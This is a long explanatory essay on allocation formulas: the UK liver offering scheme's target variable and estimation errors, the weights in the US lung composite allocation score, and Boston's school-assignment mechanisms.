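| Whole lifetime, with a transplant | 34 | 14 |
| **Gain over a lifetime** | **25** | **11** |

The 62-year-old scores about 657 days and the 30-year-old about 219, so the liver goes to the older patient, even though the younger one would gain more than twice as much over a lifetime. Even if the transplant guaranteed that the 30-year-old would survive all five years, the gain would be only 1.1 years, too little to change the ranking. Most recipients live through most of the five years, so patients' scores differ mainly because of how soon they would die without a transplant. The target variable therefore tracks need more closely than the benefit it is meant to represent.

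PSC Support is a charity for people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a liver disease that doctors typically diagnose in people in their twenties or thirties. Its *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint response from seven patient groups to a review of the scheme, attributes the limit to a lack of longer-term data when the scheme was set up. This is plausible because NHSBT's statisticians extracted the transplant records in July 2014 and the records went back to January 2006, so nobody in the data had been followed for more than eight and a half years.

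The patient groups argue that NHSBT now has enough data to give more weight to later years. That is true of survival after a transplant, but data on longer survival without one will remain scarce, because most patients have had a transplant, died or left the list within two years. Any longer forecast has to use other sources or extrapolate. NHSBT has to choose between a short period that it can measure fairly well and a long one that is closer to its stated goal.

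Even with more data, the choice of period would still favour some ages over others. LYFT, the whole-lifespan measure that the US kidney committee dropped, put the burden on older people, and counting only five years shifts it towards the young. Someone who thinks a year of life matters equally whenever it comes should prefer the longer period, but five years may seem fairer to those who think a 62-year-old has as strong a claim to the next few years as a 30-year-old. NHSBT's stated aim of maximum survival favours the longer period, but the working group decided the matter as a question of data.

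One patient group warned about the five-year limit in 2015, while the design was open to comment. In 2024, Attia and colleagues published a modelling study of age in *The Lancet Healthy Longevity*. As PSC Support quotes it, the algorithm predicts that the benefit of a transplant rises with age. Some older patients whose disease was too mild to qualify for the list would outscore many younger patients with very severe disease. These results show how the formula scores a given set of facts, so we can't infer from them how many young patients went without livers.

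A *Financial Times* investigation brought the issue to wider attention in 2023. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the newspaper that patients under 45 could not score high enough to get priority, however ill they were. Figures in NHSBT's results paper, also titled *National Liver Offering Scheme* (2021), suggest that he was right that the score disadvantaged younger patients but overstated the effect. The paper covers livers from donors who died of brain injury and compares the scheme's first full financial year with a simulation of the same patients under the version of the score that NHSBT later adopted.

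| Age | Patients on the list | Received a liver, 2018–19 | Received a liver in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17–29 | 96 | 51% | 39% |
| 30–39 | 109 | 39% | 38% |
| 40–49 | 171 | 38% | 31% |
| 50–59 | 409 | 45% | 41% |
| 60–69 | 379 | 55% | 63% |

In the simulation, 78 of 205 adults under 40 reached the top of the ranking. But patients in their sixties did much better, and those in their forties did worst. The two columns are not a clean before-and-after comparison, because the simulation gave every liver to the highest-scoring match. In practice, centres refuse offers, and after enough refusals a liver goes to whichever centre will take it, for a patient the centre chooses.

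### Liver cancer and the starting year

In March 2023 Attia and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* that the algorithm implausibly raised a patient's predicted survival if they had liver cancer. Patients expected to live longer without a transplant get lower scores, so this lowered the scores of patients with cancer.

NHSBT already knew that cancer patients were receiving few offers. Its monitoring committee had raised the issue, and in November 2019 the Liver Advisory Group agreed to set up a working group on new estimates. The group found that M1's results depended heavily on an obscure setting, the year in which a patient joined the list. M1 included this year because death rates had varied from year to year. The old data did not cover the years in which new patients joined, so the software assigned them to the earliest year available, which was 2006 for most patients and 2009 for those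 with cancer.

For patients without cancer, 2006 was the most dangerous year in the data. After adjustment for other differences, their risk in later years was 21% to 80% of the 2006 level. For cancer patients, 2009 was fairly safe. Their risk was about twice as high in 2010 and two and a half times as high in 2011, although it was lower in 2012. The default therefore exaggerated how urgently patients without cancer needed a liver compared with cancer patients.

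The group tested the effect on 1,194 patients and 559 livers. Cancer patients made up 21% of the list, but under the existing settings they came first for only 26 livers, about 5%. Changing only their starting year, from 2009 to 2011, raised the number to 104. Across all the versions tested, the number ranged from 13 to 131.

Because the results were this sensitive, the group could not choose a version on statistical grounds alone. It rejected versions in which cancer patients came first for less than 10% of livers, which it considered too little priority, or for more than 21%, which it considered too much. These are judgments about fair shares between groups of patients, which the scheme's stated aim does not mention. The group also replaced the baseline curves for survival on the list with curves built from published studies, because the UK data were so sparse after two years.

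The version it recommended raised cancer patients' share to 15%, with almost the same number of deaths as the existing settings (48, compared with 49). More livers also went to older people, because cancer patients tend to be older. Estimated patient-years, the scheme's own measure of survival, fell about 5%, from 4,086 to 3,886. The group accepted this loss to make access more equal. NHSBT put the new estimates into use on 4 October 2022, nearly three years after the advisory group had agreed to look into the problem.

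Clinicians replied to the *Lancet* letter in the same journal, and cancer patients were arguably less neglected than the score implied. Their livers usually work better than those of other patients on the list, so they are less likely to die of liver failure in the short term. They also have another route to a transplant, because centres choose who receives livers from donors whose hearts have stopped. Even before the scheme, these livers accounted for about a third of cancer patients' transplants, compared with 18% for other patients.

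But those livers are roughly twice as likely to fail. In 2018–19, 18 of the 256 cancer patients (7%) died or became too ill for a transplant, compared with 43 of the 938 other patients (5%). The numbers are small, and low priority may have caused some of the difference by making cancer patients wait. These figures give little support to the idea that cancer patients could safely wait longer.

The 2022 update also introduced an error. To simplify the models, the group kept only statistically significant factors, including whether the patient was in hospital. In the new M1 for patients without cancer, being in hospital had a hazard ratio of 0.55, as though inpatients faced about half the risk of similar patients at home. M2 raised their estimated risk after a transplant by 20%, and both effects lowered their scores.

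In NHSBT's own figures for 2018–19, 12% of inpatients died or became too ill for a transplant, compared with 4% of outpatients, which gave reason to doubt the estimate. The comparison is rough, because the hazard ratio already allows for blood results that reflect how ill someone is. The odd estimate may have arisen because hospital patients often got livers quickly, which left few deaths to observe. NHSBT's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* records that the factor was set to zero on 23 May 2023, after discussion by the monitoring committee and a core group of liver advisers. The hazard ratio had been in the methods paper since November 2021.

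### Whether the scheme reduced deaths

The main argument for the scheme is that fewer people died waiting. Allen and colleagues reported in 2024 that deaths on the list had fallen in the scheme's first two years. Results over a longer period are more mixed. Before the scheme, 10–11% of patients died or became too ill within a year of joining the list. Since then, that share has varied between 6% and 12%. The share within two years of joining was 12–14% before the scheme and 9–14% afterwards. Survival one year after a transplant has not changed significantly, so the scheme does not appear to have reduced deaths on the list by giving livers to patients who then died soon after surgery.

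The pandemic makes the later years hard to interpret. NHSBT suspended named offers for adults on the ordinary list between March and July 2020, and several centres closed temporarily the following winter. An untested software change also affected the rankings for eight days in September 2019.

The early fall in deaths is good evidence for the scheme as a whole but weak evidence for its target variable, because NHSBT made two large changes on the same day. It began sharing livers nationally and ranking patients by benefit. In the original simulation, ranking by need prevented just as many deaths. The score also determines fewer allocations than its critics and defenders sometimes imply. Of the livers from brain-injury donors that centres transplanted after an offer at the ordinary adult stage or later, about 70% went to patients ranked by the score. Most of the rest were allocated through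 open offers after repeated refusals.

### The target and the inputs

Narayanan and colleagues, writing about the liver scheme in 2024, argued that the choice of target matters more than the choice of inputs, such as age, sex or race, which arguments about fair algorithms often focus on. Their argument builds on *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), in which Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and colleagues criticise systems that use machine learning to predict an outcome for each person and then base decisions on those predictions. They object, among other things, that what developers can measure often differs from what people care about, that accurate predictions need not lead to good decisions, and that the people affected have little chance to contest the result. They found that their criticisms applied to all eight systems they examined, and concluded that developers should have to show that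 a system is not harmful before anyone uses it.

The effect of age in the liver score supports their view of targets. Being 30 lowers a patient's score under the five-year target but would raise it under a lifetime target. Deleting age from the formula would be a blunter remedy than changing the target. Two patients who differed only in age would then score the same, but disease type and kidney function vary with age and would bring back part of the effect.

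The argument works less well for cancer patients. The starting year made their wait look safe, and an implausible hazard ratio for inpatients was kept because of a significance test. Both errors came from the estimates, so even a perfect choice of target would not have prevented them. A review of the target alone would have missed them, just as a check on accuracy over five years would have missed the problem with age.

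A liver scheme can avoid prediction only by using a queue or a lottery. Ranking by need also requires a forecast of who will die soonest, but it requires only M1. In NHSBT's simulation, ranking by need did almost as well as the more complicated score, so developers would have found it hard to justify that score if they had been required to.

Measures of survival, over any period, also leave out how patients live while they wait. One woman, who waited two years for a transplant, told PSC Support that constant itching from her liver disease had made sleep almost impossible and stopped her from holding down a job. The scheme handles some such patients separately because a high risk of death is not their main problem. When a liver reaches the ordinary adult stage, the software makes a random draw that gives a 10% chance of offering it to this group, whose members are ranked by waiting time. The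 draw sets aside livers for people the score would serve badly, but it doesn't help patients on the main list who suffer just as much.

### The 2025 review

NHSBT began a formal review after the scheme had run for more than five years. Doug Thorburn, a London liver specialist who had chaired the Liver Advisory Group during the earlier update, led it. In September 2025 NHSBT presented draft recommendations to patients. PSC Support's *NLOS*, the charity's reply, refers to several of them:

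- Base priority on need, and measure need by quality of life and other clinical factors as well as UKELD.
- Stop using age as an unadjusted variable.
- Let patients appeal against their priority.
- Publish a tool with which people can calculate scores.
- Bring cancer patients and those now in the separate draw into one system, with standard extra points for certain diagnoses.

Moving from benefit to need would bring the stated target closer to what the score already mostly measures. This change alone would not help younger patients. In the invented case above, the 62-year-old would also come first on need, because they would die sooner without a transplant. The proposal on age therefore matters, but its effect will depend on what "unadjusted" means and whether NHSBT removes age altogether or only limits its influence.

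Quality of life will be harder to add. The review accepted that doctors lack validated tools for measuring it in these patients, and PSC Support agrees. Any questionnaire NHSBT adopts will be another target variable standing in for a construct, with the added difficulty that patients and doctors will know how the answers will be used.

A public calculator and an appeals process would address the complaint that patients cannot understand or challenge their scores. They could also have exposed some of the errors earlier. With a calculator, anyone could have entered the same patient twice, first as being at home and then as being in hospital, and seen the score drop.

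PSC Support is mainly worried about delay, noting that changes agreed earlier had still not been made after more than five years. It wants NHSBT to make them before or alongside the redesign. It also asks that, until the new system has proved fair, centres keep control of livers from donors whose hearts have stopped, because doctors have used those livers to help patients whom the score disadvantages.

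The policy that took effect on 3 October 2025 still ranked patients by the Transplant Benefit Score. In November, statisticians at NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT) were working out the effects of the recommendations, according to its *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research* (2025). NHSBT's *Medical Director Bulletin* (December 2025) announced that the review was complete and that implementation would come next, but gave no date for a new scheme. Lisa Mumford, NHSBT's head of organ donation and transplantation studies, will lead the implementation with Ian Rowe, a Leeds liver specialist who sat on the group that updated the score and co-wrote both of Attia's critical papers.

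## Setting the weights between competing values

Unlike the UK liver score, which targets only survival, US lung allocation pursues several aims, so its designers had to decide how much of one to give up for another. On 9 March 2023 the OPTN began ranking lung patients by a composite allocation score, which rates each patient on nine attributes, multiplies each rating by a weight and adds up the results. The score replaced categories that the software had worked through in order. The OPTN's lung committee published the surveys, simulations and minutes behind the weights, so outsiders can see where most of the numbers came from.

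### What a hard boundary did

*A revealed preference analysis to develop composite scores approximating lung allocation policy* (Stewart, Wood and colleagues, 2021) describes the old rule, which sorted patients for lungs from adult donors into 36 categories by distance, age and blood type. Patients at hospitals within 250 nautical miles (about 288 ordinary miles) of the donor came first, then those between 250 and 500, and so on outwards. Everyone in one category received offers before anyone in the next.

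The lung allocation score (LAS) measured medical priority on a scale from 0 to 100, but this priority counted only within a category. The score combined a patient's expected survival over the next year with and without a transplant, and gave survival without a transplant twice as much weight.

Suppose patient A has an LAS of 50 and is 200 nautical miles from the donor, while patient B has an LAS of 90 and is 251 nautical miles away. B is much more likely to die soon, but A would have gotten the lungs because B was one mile outside the 250-mile circle around the donor. The OPTN calls this kind of cutoff a hard boundary. It introduced the circles in 2017, after Miriam Holman's lawsuit over the old service areas, which had caused the same problem at the edge of New York.

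### The formula

Miller and Alcorn (2021), in *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs*, set out the replacement that the OPTN's board considered in December 2021:

Composite allocation score = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + W₉R₉

Each W is a weight, and the nine weights add up to 100. Each R is the patient's rating on one attribute, from 0 to 1. Urgency has a weight of 25, so a patient with an urgency rating of 0.75608 gets 0.75608 × 25 = 18.902 points for urgency. The patient with the highest total gets the first offer.

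| Attribute | Weight | How the rating works |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency: expected survival over one year without a transplant | 25 | Curve that rises fastest for patients with only days to live |
| Expected survival over five years after a transplant | 25 | Straight line |
| Blood type | 5 | Steep curve, by share of donors ruled out |
| Sensitisation | 5 | Same curve |
| Height | 5 | Same curve |
| Under 18 when listed | 20 | All or nothing |
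| Earlier living organ donation | 5 | All or nothing |
| Travel cost | 5 | Falls with distance, fastest between 45 and 90 nautical miles |
| Other benefits of being close | 5 | Full rating up to 45 nautical miles, then a sharp drop |

The shapes of the rating scales also reflect value judgments. The committee treated survival after a transplant as a question of total benefit, so every extra day earns the same number of points. It treated urgency as a question of fairness, since someone who can wait four days loses a quarter of their remaining chances by waiting one day, while someone who can wait 100 days loses 1%.

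Blood type, sensitisation and height share one curve because each can make a patient hard to match. A patient whose blood type rules out half of all donors gets the same points as one whose immune system rules out half. The curve is steep because going from one matching donor in 100 to two improves a patient's chances far more than going from 97 to 98.

### Estimating the weights in the old rule

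Before choosing new weights, the committee wanted to know how the old rule had weighted the competing values. The rule had no explicit weights, so Stewart and colleagues estimated them from its rankings. Economists use this technique, revealed preference analysis, to infer what people value from their choices, but here the rankings came from software applying a fixed policy.

The data were 6,466 match runs from 2018 for lungs from adult donors, with an average of 402 patients in each. The model assumes that every patient has a hidden priority score, v. The chance that a given patient comes first is eᵛ divided by the sum of eᵛ for everyone on the list. The model then removes that patient and applies the same formula to second place, and so on down. The researchers looked for the coefficients that made the actual rankings most likely, and obtained:

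v = 0.040 × LAS − 0.007 × distance in nautical miles ± 1.008 for blood type − 1.601 if under 12

The blood type term is positive if the patient's type is identical to the donor's and negative otherwise. Children under 12 lose points because the old rule ranked them lower for adult lungs. In the example above, A would score 1.608 and B 2.851, so B would have received the lungs even under a score that imitated the old policy. The imitation matched the real rankings closely, with an average rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 is a perfect match.

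To turn coefficients into weights, the researchers multiplied each one by the range of its variable in the data. Distances ran from 0 to 4,415 nautical miles, so distance could change a score by up to 30.9 points. The LAS, which measures medical priority, could change it by 3.8, blood type by 2.0 and age by 1.6. Distance therefore had 81% of the total weight and the LAS 10%. "Many folks were shocked to see how heavily it was weighted," James Alcorn, a policy strategist at UNOS, said in UNOS's *Building a new, more flexible system for organ allocation*.

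The 81% weight on distance is less reliable than it looks because it depends on how far away the most distant patients in the data were. If the range had stopped at 1,000 nautical miles, the same coefficients would have given distance a weight of about 48%. The model also averages two extremes, since under the old rule distance had no effect within a circle but was decisive across its edge. The exchange rates between attributes don't depend on the range and are still striking. Being 143 nautical miles closer was worth as much as 25 LAS points.

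### Asking people to compare attributes in pairs

The OPTN then asked people what the weights should be. It used the analytic hierarchy process, which Thomas Saaty developed for decisions with several goals. Participants see two attributes at a time, say which matters more, and rate how much more on a scale from 1 (equal) to 9. The lung exercise had six attributes, which make 15 pairs.

A smaller example with three attributes shows how the answers become weights. Someone says that urgency is twice as important as survival after a transplant and six times as important as distance, and that survival is four times as important as distance. Each cell in the table gives the importance of the row's attribute relative to the column's.

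| | Urgency | Survival | Distance | Cube root of the row's product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 1 | 2 | 6 | 2.289 | 58.8% |
| Survival | 1/2 | 1 | 4 | 1.260 | 32.3% |
| Distance | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1 | 0.347 | 8.9% |

Each row's weight is the cube root of the product of its three numbers, divided by the sum of all the cube roots, 3.896.

The answers are slightly inconsistent. If urgency is worth twice survival and survival four times distance, urgency should be worth eight times distance, but this person said six. The consistency ratio measures this mismatch. The first step in calculating it is to multiply each number in a row by the weight of its column, add up the row, and divide by the row's own weight. For urgency, this gives (1 × 0.588 + 2 × 0.323 + 6 × 0.089) ÷ 0.588, or about 3.009. The other rows give the same result, whereas perfectly consistent answers would give exactly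 3. The consistency index is (3.009 − 3) ÷ 2, or about 0.0046. Dividing this by 0.58, the average index for random answers about three attributes, gives a consistency ratio of about 0.008.

Saaty's rule of thumb is to accept consistency ratios up to 0.1. If the person had instead called distance twice as important as urgency, the three answers would have been circular and the ratio would have been 0.79. A low ratio shows only that the answers agree with one another, which they can do perfectly even if the person misunderstood the question.

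### Who answered, and what they wanted

The exercise ran during a public consultation in the summer of 2020, and 196 people took part. According to OPTN minutes (2020), 44% worked in transplant hospitals and 31% were patients, relatives or donors. Only about ten people in that second group were waiting for a transplant or related to someone who was. Many patients came from around Washington, D.C., because a committee member there had encouraged them to take part.

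Most groups ranked children and survival after a transplant near the top, and distance and earlier organ donation near the bottom. Staff of organ procurement organisations ranked earlier donation highest and cared more about distance than the other groups did. One committee member thought this was because her own organisation mostly handled kidneys, for which earlier donors already had priority.

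UNOS staff told the committee that informed answers mattered more than a large sample. That is a better reason to read participants' comments than to rely on their percentages. The committee later cited the survey's figures for distance and for children when it defended its own figures, so it mattered who had replied.

The committee did the exercise too, and agreed with the public about distance. It gave distance 9% of the weight and the public gave it 10%, compared with an estimated 81% in the old rule. But the committee weighted urgency against survival after a transplant at about 75 to 25, while the public weighted them about equally.

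Much of that gap may have come from the wording of the exercise, which defined survival as living for one year after the transplant. According to minutes from the OPTN (2020), committee members said they had answered on that basis and would have answered differently about long-term survival. The committee's chair observed that almost all recipients live for a year, so the measure hardly distinguishes between them. Many members of the public had written comments about longer survival, so the actual disagreement between the two groups may have been smaller.

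### Trying the weights on simulated patients

In November 2020 the committee asked SRTR to simulate four sets of weights. One put 40 points on distance, and another put 40 on how hard a patient is to match. The other two differed only in how they divided 42 points between urgency and survival after a transplant. One of these kept the old score's two-to-one ratio, with 28 points for urgency and 14 for survival, and the other gave 21 to each, as the public preferred.

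The choice of weights can decide who gets the lungs. Patient X is very ill, with ratings of 0.9 for urgency and 0.3 for survival. Patient Y is rated 0.5 for urgency and 0.8 for survival, and the two patients are otherwise equal.

| | Weights of 28 and 14 | Weights of 21 and 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Patient X | 25.2 + 4.2 = **29.4** | 18.9 + 6.3 = **25.2** |
| Patient Y | 14.0 + 11.2 = **25.2** | 10.5 + 16.8 = **27.3** |

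X leads under the first set and Y under the second. The order flips when urgency gets fewer than about 23.3 of the 42 points.

The choice of weights made much less difference for the waiting list as a whole. Deaths on the list fell by about half under both sets of weights, according to minutes from the OPTN (2021). The committee had trouble understanding why changing the weight on survival did so little (OPTN subcommittee minutes, 2021). SRTR then replaced one-year survival with five-year survival, and differences between age groups appeared. About 90% of recipients live at least a year, so the one-year measure had given most of them nearly the same rating, and changing its weight could do little to separate them.

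### Working backwards from the results

The committee had been following the usual routine of picking weights, simulating the results and trying again. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) offered to start from the results instead. *Applying Analytics to Design Lung Transplant Allocation Policy* (Papalexopoulos, Alcorn and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool that lets a committee choose the results it wants and then finds weights to produce them.

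Simulating a single set of weights takes a long time, so the researchers built a fast approximation:

1. They generated many random sets of weights and ran each through SRTR's simulator.
2. For each result, such as deaths or median travel distance, they fitted a simple formula: result ≈ β₁w₁ + β₂w₂ + … + β₆w₆ + γ. Here w₁ to w₆ are the weights, and the βs and γ are numbers that make the formula match the simulations as closely as possible.
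3. They asked an optimiser for the weights with the fewest deaths, subject to limits on the other results. In one version, gaps in transplant rates by age, sex, height and blood type could be no worse than under the old rule, and organs could travel no further.
4. They changed one limit a little at a time and recorded the lowest number of deaths each time. Plotted together, these results form a trade-off curve.

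The curve for distance bent at a weight of about 10%. Lower weights made organs travel further but saved few extra lives, while higher weights quickly increased deaths. Even with the median travel distance unchanged, the best weights prevented more than 100 deaths a year. Across 10,000 random sets of weights, patients with type O blood gained as the weight on being hard to match grew, but gaps between blood types widened. This helped the committee justify a blood type weight of only 5%.

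One committee member welcomed the curves because most of the weights were abstract, according to minutes from the OPTN (2021). Another was uneasy that the curves relied on data from patients in 2009 to 2011, before hospitals' travel habits changed. MIT offered to check a sample of the results against newer data.

People have to decide which results matter before an optimiser can set the weights. In one published example, the team asked for the fewest deaths, subject to constraints on travel and children's access to transplants. The optimiser gave no weight to whether patients were hard to match or had previously donated an organ, because nobody had set a target for either. Requiring gaps between groups to be "no worse" than before is also a value judgment, since it means accepting the old gaps as a starting point.

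On 31 March 2021 the committee voted 12 to 0 for a second round of simulations, this time using five-year survival. The weights recorded at the meeting added up to 105%, which the committee's leaders later corrected (OPTN, 2021). *Expected effect of the lung Composite Allocation Score system* (Valapour, Lehr and colleagues, 2022) reports the results for patients on the waiting list in 2018 and 2019. The table shows the old rule and three of the six new sets of weights. It lists urgency and survival first and the total weight on distance last.

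| | Old rule | 25, 25, 10 (adopted) | 20, 20, 20 | 33, 17, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths on the waiting list | 435 | 260 | 280 | 231 |
| Recipients who died within two years | 23.4% | 23.4% | 24.1% | 23.7% |
| Median distance (nautical miles) | 195 | 353 | 236 | 345 |
| Organs likely to fly | 81% | 79% | 69% | 78% |

All six sets of weights reduced deaths on the list by 36% to 47%. Even the first-round set with 40 points on distance produced fewer deaths than the old rule. Most of the predicted gain therefore came from removing the hard boundaries, and the exact weights, which the committee argued over at length, affected a smaller part of it.

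### Where the final weights departed from the survey

The committee gave urgency and five-year survival 25 points each, which matched the public's answers but went against the committee's earlier preference for urgency. Miller and Alcorn justify the choice with simulations in which equal weights produced the best combined survival before and after a transplant.

The totals in the table don't clearly support that claim. Equal weights led to 29 more deaths on the waiting list than a two-to-one split, while deaths within two years of a transplant fell by about 0.3 percentage points, or roughly 14 people in 5,100 transplants. Miller and Alcorn instead measured one-year survival on the list, which may explain the discrepancy. The difference is small either way, so the case for equal weights depends mainly on how much one values longer survival after a transplant.

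Some commenters wanted less weight on survival after a transplant because it is harder to predict. Given two recipients, the five-year model correctly identifies which will live longer about 59% of the time, similar to the forecast in the UK liver score. The committee replied that usefulness still deserved equal weight. A weak model has less effect on the ranking than its 25 points suggest if it is well calibrated, because it then predicts similar survival for most patients.

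The final weights differ most clearly from the survey on past organ donation. The public's answers implied a weight of about 12%, but 10 of the 15 committee members who voted in an informal poll wanted to drop the factor. One said that a kidney donor's need for a lung isn't caused by the donation. The OPTN's ethics committee supported giving past donors priority for any organ they need, and the lung committee settled on 5%.

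A weight of 12% would have taken points from other attributes, as Miller and Alcorn say, but if the other weights had all shrunk in proportion, patients who had never donated would have stayed in the same order relative to one another. The choice of weight was mainly about how far to move up a very small number of donors.

The 20 points given to children were close to the public's figure. Two of the four sets of weights in the first round had given children 31 points and the other two had given them 20, and MIT's curves showed that going above 20 would raise children's transplant rates little further. For distance, the survey and the trade-off curve both supported a weight of about 10 points, which the committee chose.

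### What a weight means

The effect of a weight depends on its rating scale. Urgency and survival after a transplant each carry 25 points, but the urgency points are spread over one year of expected life and the survival points over five. On average, one day less of expected life on the waiting list therefore adds five times as many points as one extra day after a transplant. The urgency scale is also curved, which makes the difference even larger for the most urgent patients.

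The public had compared urgency with survival over one year. When the committee extended the period to five years, each day after a transplant counted for less, but forecast survival differed more between patients. It also varied more with age, so younger adults moved up the ranking and older ones moved down. People who had called the two attributes "equally important" had not agreed to that change, or to any particular ranking of patients.

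The pairwise method asks people about attributes without showing them the consequences of their answers. UNOS staff later translated the answers into exchange rates. The committee's answers gave one day less of expected survival on the waiting list the same weight as being 47 nautical miles closer. The equivalent distance was 27 nautical miles by the public's answers and 1.2 under the old rule. One committee member found the figures unsettling and said they would have answered differently if the questions had included numbers. Staff had considered asking people to choose between detailed scenarios, but thought that worked less well with patients. Even the simpler exercise was hard on some patients, who felt they were playing God.

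The committee dealt with this partly by treating the survey as a starting point and then looking at simulated results. It also used a public tool that showed how new weights would reorder the patients on sample match runs. Both steps showed members the effects of their preferences, but most survey respondents never got a chance to revise their answers. Another remedy is to ask people about outcomes for the whole population from the start.

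### Letting one value buy out another

In a weighted sum, enough points on one attribute can make up for a low rating on another. A child under 12 in the sicker of the OPTN's two groups for young children gets 1.9 points for urgency (corresponding to 247 days of expected survival without a transplant), 18.6 for survival after a transplant and 20 for age, about 40.5 in total. An adult who may die tomorrow gets close to 25 for urgency. All else being equal, the adult ranks above the child only if their expected survival after a transplant is more than about 3.1 of the next five years.

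People who believe that the dying should always come first will reject this result. Others will accept it because the child has had less life, an argument that several committee members made. One member found the priority harder to justify when comparing a 17-year-old and a 19-year-old with the same disease. The 20 points depend on the patient's age at listing, so a few weeks' difference in age can give medically similar patients different scores. The committee considered a sliding scale but lacked the evidence to design one, and it kept the age cutoff even though the system was meant to remove such boundaries. It also added a new cutoff, under which patients who need a kidney or liver with their lungs get priority for both organs only at a score of 28 or more.

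Sorting candidates into categories still involves trade-offs between values. Under the old rule, a single mile at the edge of a circle could outweigh any amount of urgency. A weighted sum limits how much each attribute can count, and distance can now contribute no more than 10 points. Strict priority still makes sense when the aim is to guarantee something, as with the kidney rule's national priority for the most highly sensitised patients. The OPTN's ethics committee concluded that weighted scores are justifiable overall despite the hurdles (OPTN, 2021).

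### Expected results for lungs, and the other organs

The simulations predicted that most groups of lung patients would gain, but unequally. The new scores would cut the ratio of transplant rates between the best-served and worst-served regions from four to about two. Children and short patients would get transplants faster. The share of recipients aged 65 or over would fall from 36% to between 30% and 33%, although fewer people that age would die waiting. Transplant rates would rise for Latino patients and fall for white and Black patients in most versions. The forecast for blood type proved wrong, and the OPTN had to correct the blood type ratings after launch.

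The OPTN planned to start with lungs. *Update on the Continuous Distribution of Organs Project* (Alcorn, 2020) lists kidneys and pancreases next, then livers and intestines, and hearts last. Each organ's committee would use the same five broad goals but choose its own attributes, rating scales and weights. If there was no way to predict survival after transplanting a given organ, the survival goal would have a weight of zero until someone developed one.

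Work on the kidney score had begun by August 2020, but hospitals were still using the four KDPI sequences in late 2025. One reason the kidney score is harder to design is that the board wants it to reduce the number of kidneys that go unused. Hospitals usually accept lungs within the first few offers, so the ranking largely determines who gets them. Hospitals often turn down a kidney or liver many times, so a patient's place in the ranking is a weaker guide to who will receive the organ.

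## Choosing the assignment procedure and the order in which seats are filled

Besides setting priorities, a school district has to choose a procedure for combining them with families' lists. Different procedures can assign children to different schools even when the priorities and lists are the same. In 2005 Boston replaced a procedure that put families at a disadvantage if they listed their true preferences. In 2013 the city learned that, because of the order in which its software filled seats, a promise to neighbourhood children had had almost no effect.

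### Settling first choices first

Economists call Boston's old procedure the Boston mechanism, although Cambridge, Denver, Minneapolis and Seattle used it too. In the first round, each school admits the children who listed it first, in priority order, until it is full. These places are final. In the second round, schools with seats left admit the remaining children who listed them second, again in priority order, and so on down the lists.

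In this invented example, three schools have one seat each. Children who live near a school have priority there, and one lottery ranks everyone else. Ana has the best lottery number, then Cara, then Ben.

| Child | Order of preference | Neighbourhood school |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Oak, Elm, Pine | Elm |
| Ben | Elm, Oak, Pine | Oak |
| Cara | Elm, Oak, Pine | None |

Elm's priority order is therefore Ana, Cara, Ben, and Oak's is Ben, Ana, Cara.

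Suppose all three families list their true preferences. Ana gets Oak because nobody else lists it first. Ben and Cara both list Elm first, and Cara gets it because she has the better lottery number. Ben's second choice is Oak, where he has priority over everyone, but Ana already has the seat. He ends up at Pine, his last choice.

Ben would have got Oak if he had listed it first. But then Ana would have lost Oak, found Elm full and gone to Pine, even though she has top priority at Elm. To protect herself against this, she would have to list Elm first, so each family has to guess what the others will do.

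### Deferred acceptance with the same children

Under deferred acceptance, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962, no place is final until the end. With the same honest lists, it works as follows:

1. Ana applies to Oak, which holds her. Ben and Cara apply to Elm, which holds Cara and rejects Ben.
2. Ben applies to Oak. He has priority over Ana, so Oak holds him and rejects her.
3. Ana applies to Elm. She has priority over Cara, so Elm holds her and rejects Cara.
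4. Cara applies to Oak, which keeps Ben and rejects her.
5. Cara applies to Pine, which holds her. No rejected child has a school left to try, so all the places become final.

Ben now gets Oak without having to hide that he prefers Elm. A child who lists a school second keeps the same priority there, because the school can still drop a child it has tentatively accepted. Deferred acceptance is strategy-proof for families, meaning no child can get a better place by misreporting preferences, whatever the others do. This guarantee requires that families can list as many schools as they like, whereas Boston had previously allowed five.

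The result is also stable, meaning that no child would rather be at a school that has an empty seat or has admitted someone with lower priority there. Cara would rather be at Elm, but Ana has higher priority there. Under the Boston mechanism, Ben could have objected that Oak admitted Ana despite his higher priority.

Stability can leave an assignment inefficient, meaning that some children could do better without making anyone worse off. Ana is at Elm and Ben is at Oak, but each would prefer the other's place. If they swapped, both would be better off and Cara would still be at Pine. Deferred acceptance rules out the swap because Ben has lower priority than Cara at Elm. Since Cara is at Pine either way, this protection only assures her that nobody with lower priority got a seat she wanted.

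### Letting children trade priorities

A procedure called top trading cycles allows the swap. Each child points to their favourite school, and each school points to the child with the highest priority there. Ana points to Oak, Oak points to Ben, Ben points to Elm, and Elm points to Ana. This closes a loop, so Ana gets Oak and Ben gets Elm. The software then repeats the process with the remaining children and seats, which sends Cara to Pine.

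| | Boston mechanism | Deferred acceptance | Top trading cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Oak (1st choice) | Elm (2nd) | Oak (1st) |
| Ben | Pine (3rd) | Oak (2nd) | Elm (1st) |
| Cara | Elm (1st) | Pine (3rd) | Pine (3rd) |
| Is it always safe to rank honestly? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Is the result always stable? | No | Yes | No |
| Is the result always efficient? | Only if families rank honestly | No | Yes |

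No procedure can guarantee both stability and efficiency. Deferred acceptance gives every child the best place they could have in any stable assignment, but in this example Ana and Ben could still both do better. The list of priorities doesn't define what a priority means, so the district has to decide. Deferred acceptance is the better choice if a priority is a claim that nobody with a weaker claim may override, and top trading cycles is better if a family may exchange its priority for a place it likes more.

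### Who lost by ranking honestly

Boston officials at first doubted that parents misreported their preferences. In *Changing the Boston School Choice Mechanism*, Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues (2006) recall asking them to name the city's most popular elementary school, and the officials named the Lyndon. When asked whether every nearby family ranked it first, the officials said of course not, because nobody could get in without priority.

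The lists families submitted in 2001–02 show the same caution. The Lyndon had 50 seats, and 151 families ranked it first, but only 45 ranked it second. The West Zone Parents Group advised its members to follow a popular first choice with a less popular, "safe" second one. The school district also suggested in its guide that families consider less popular schools.

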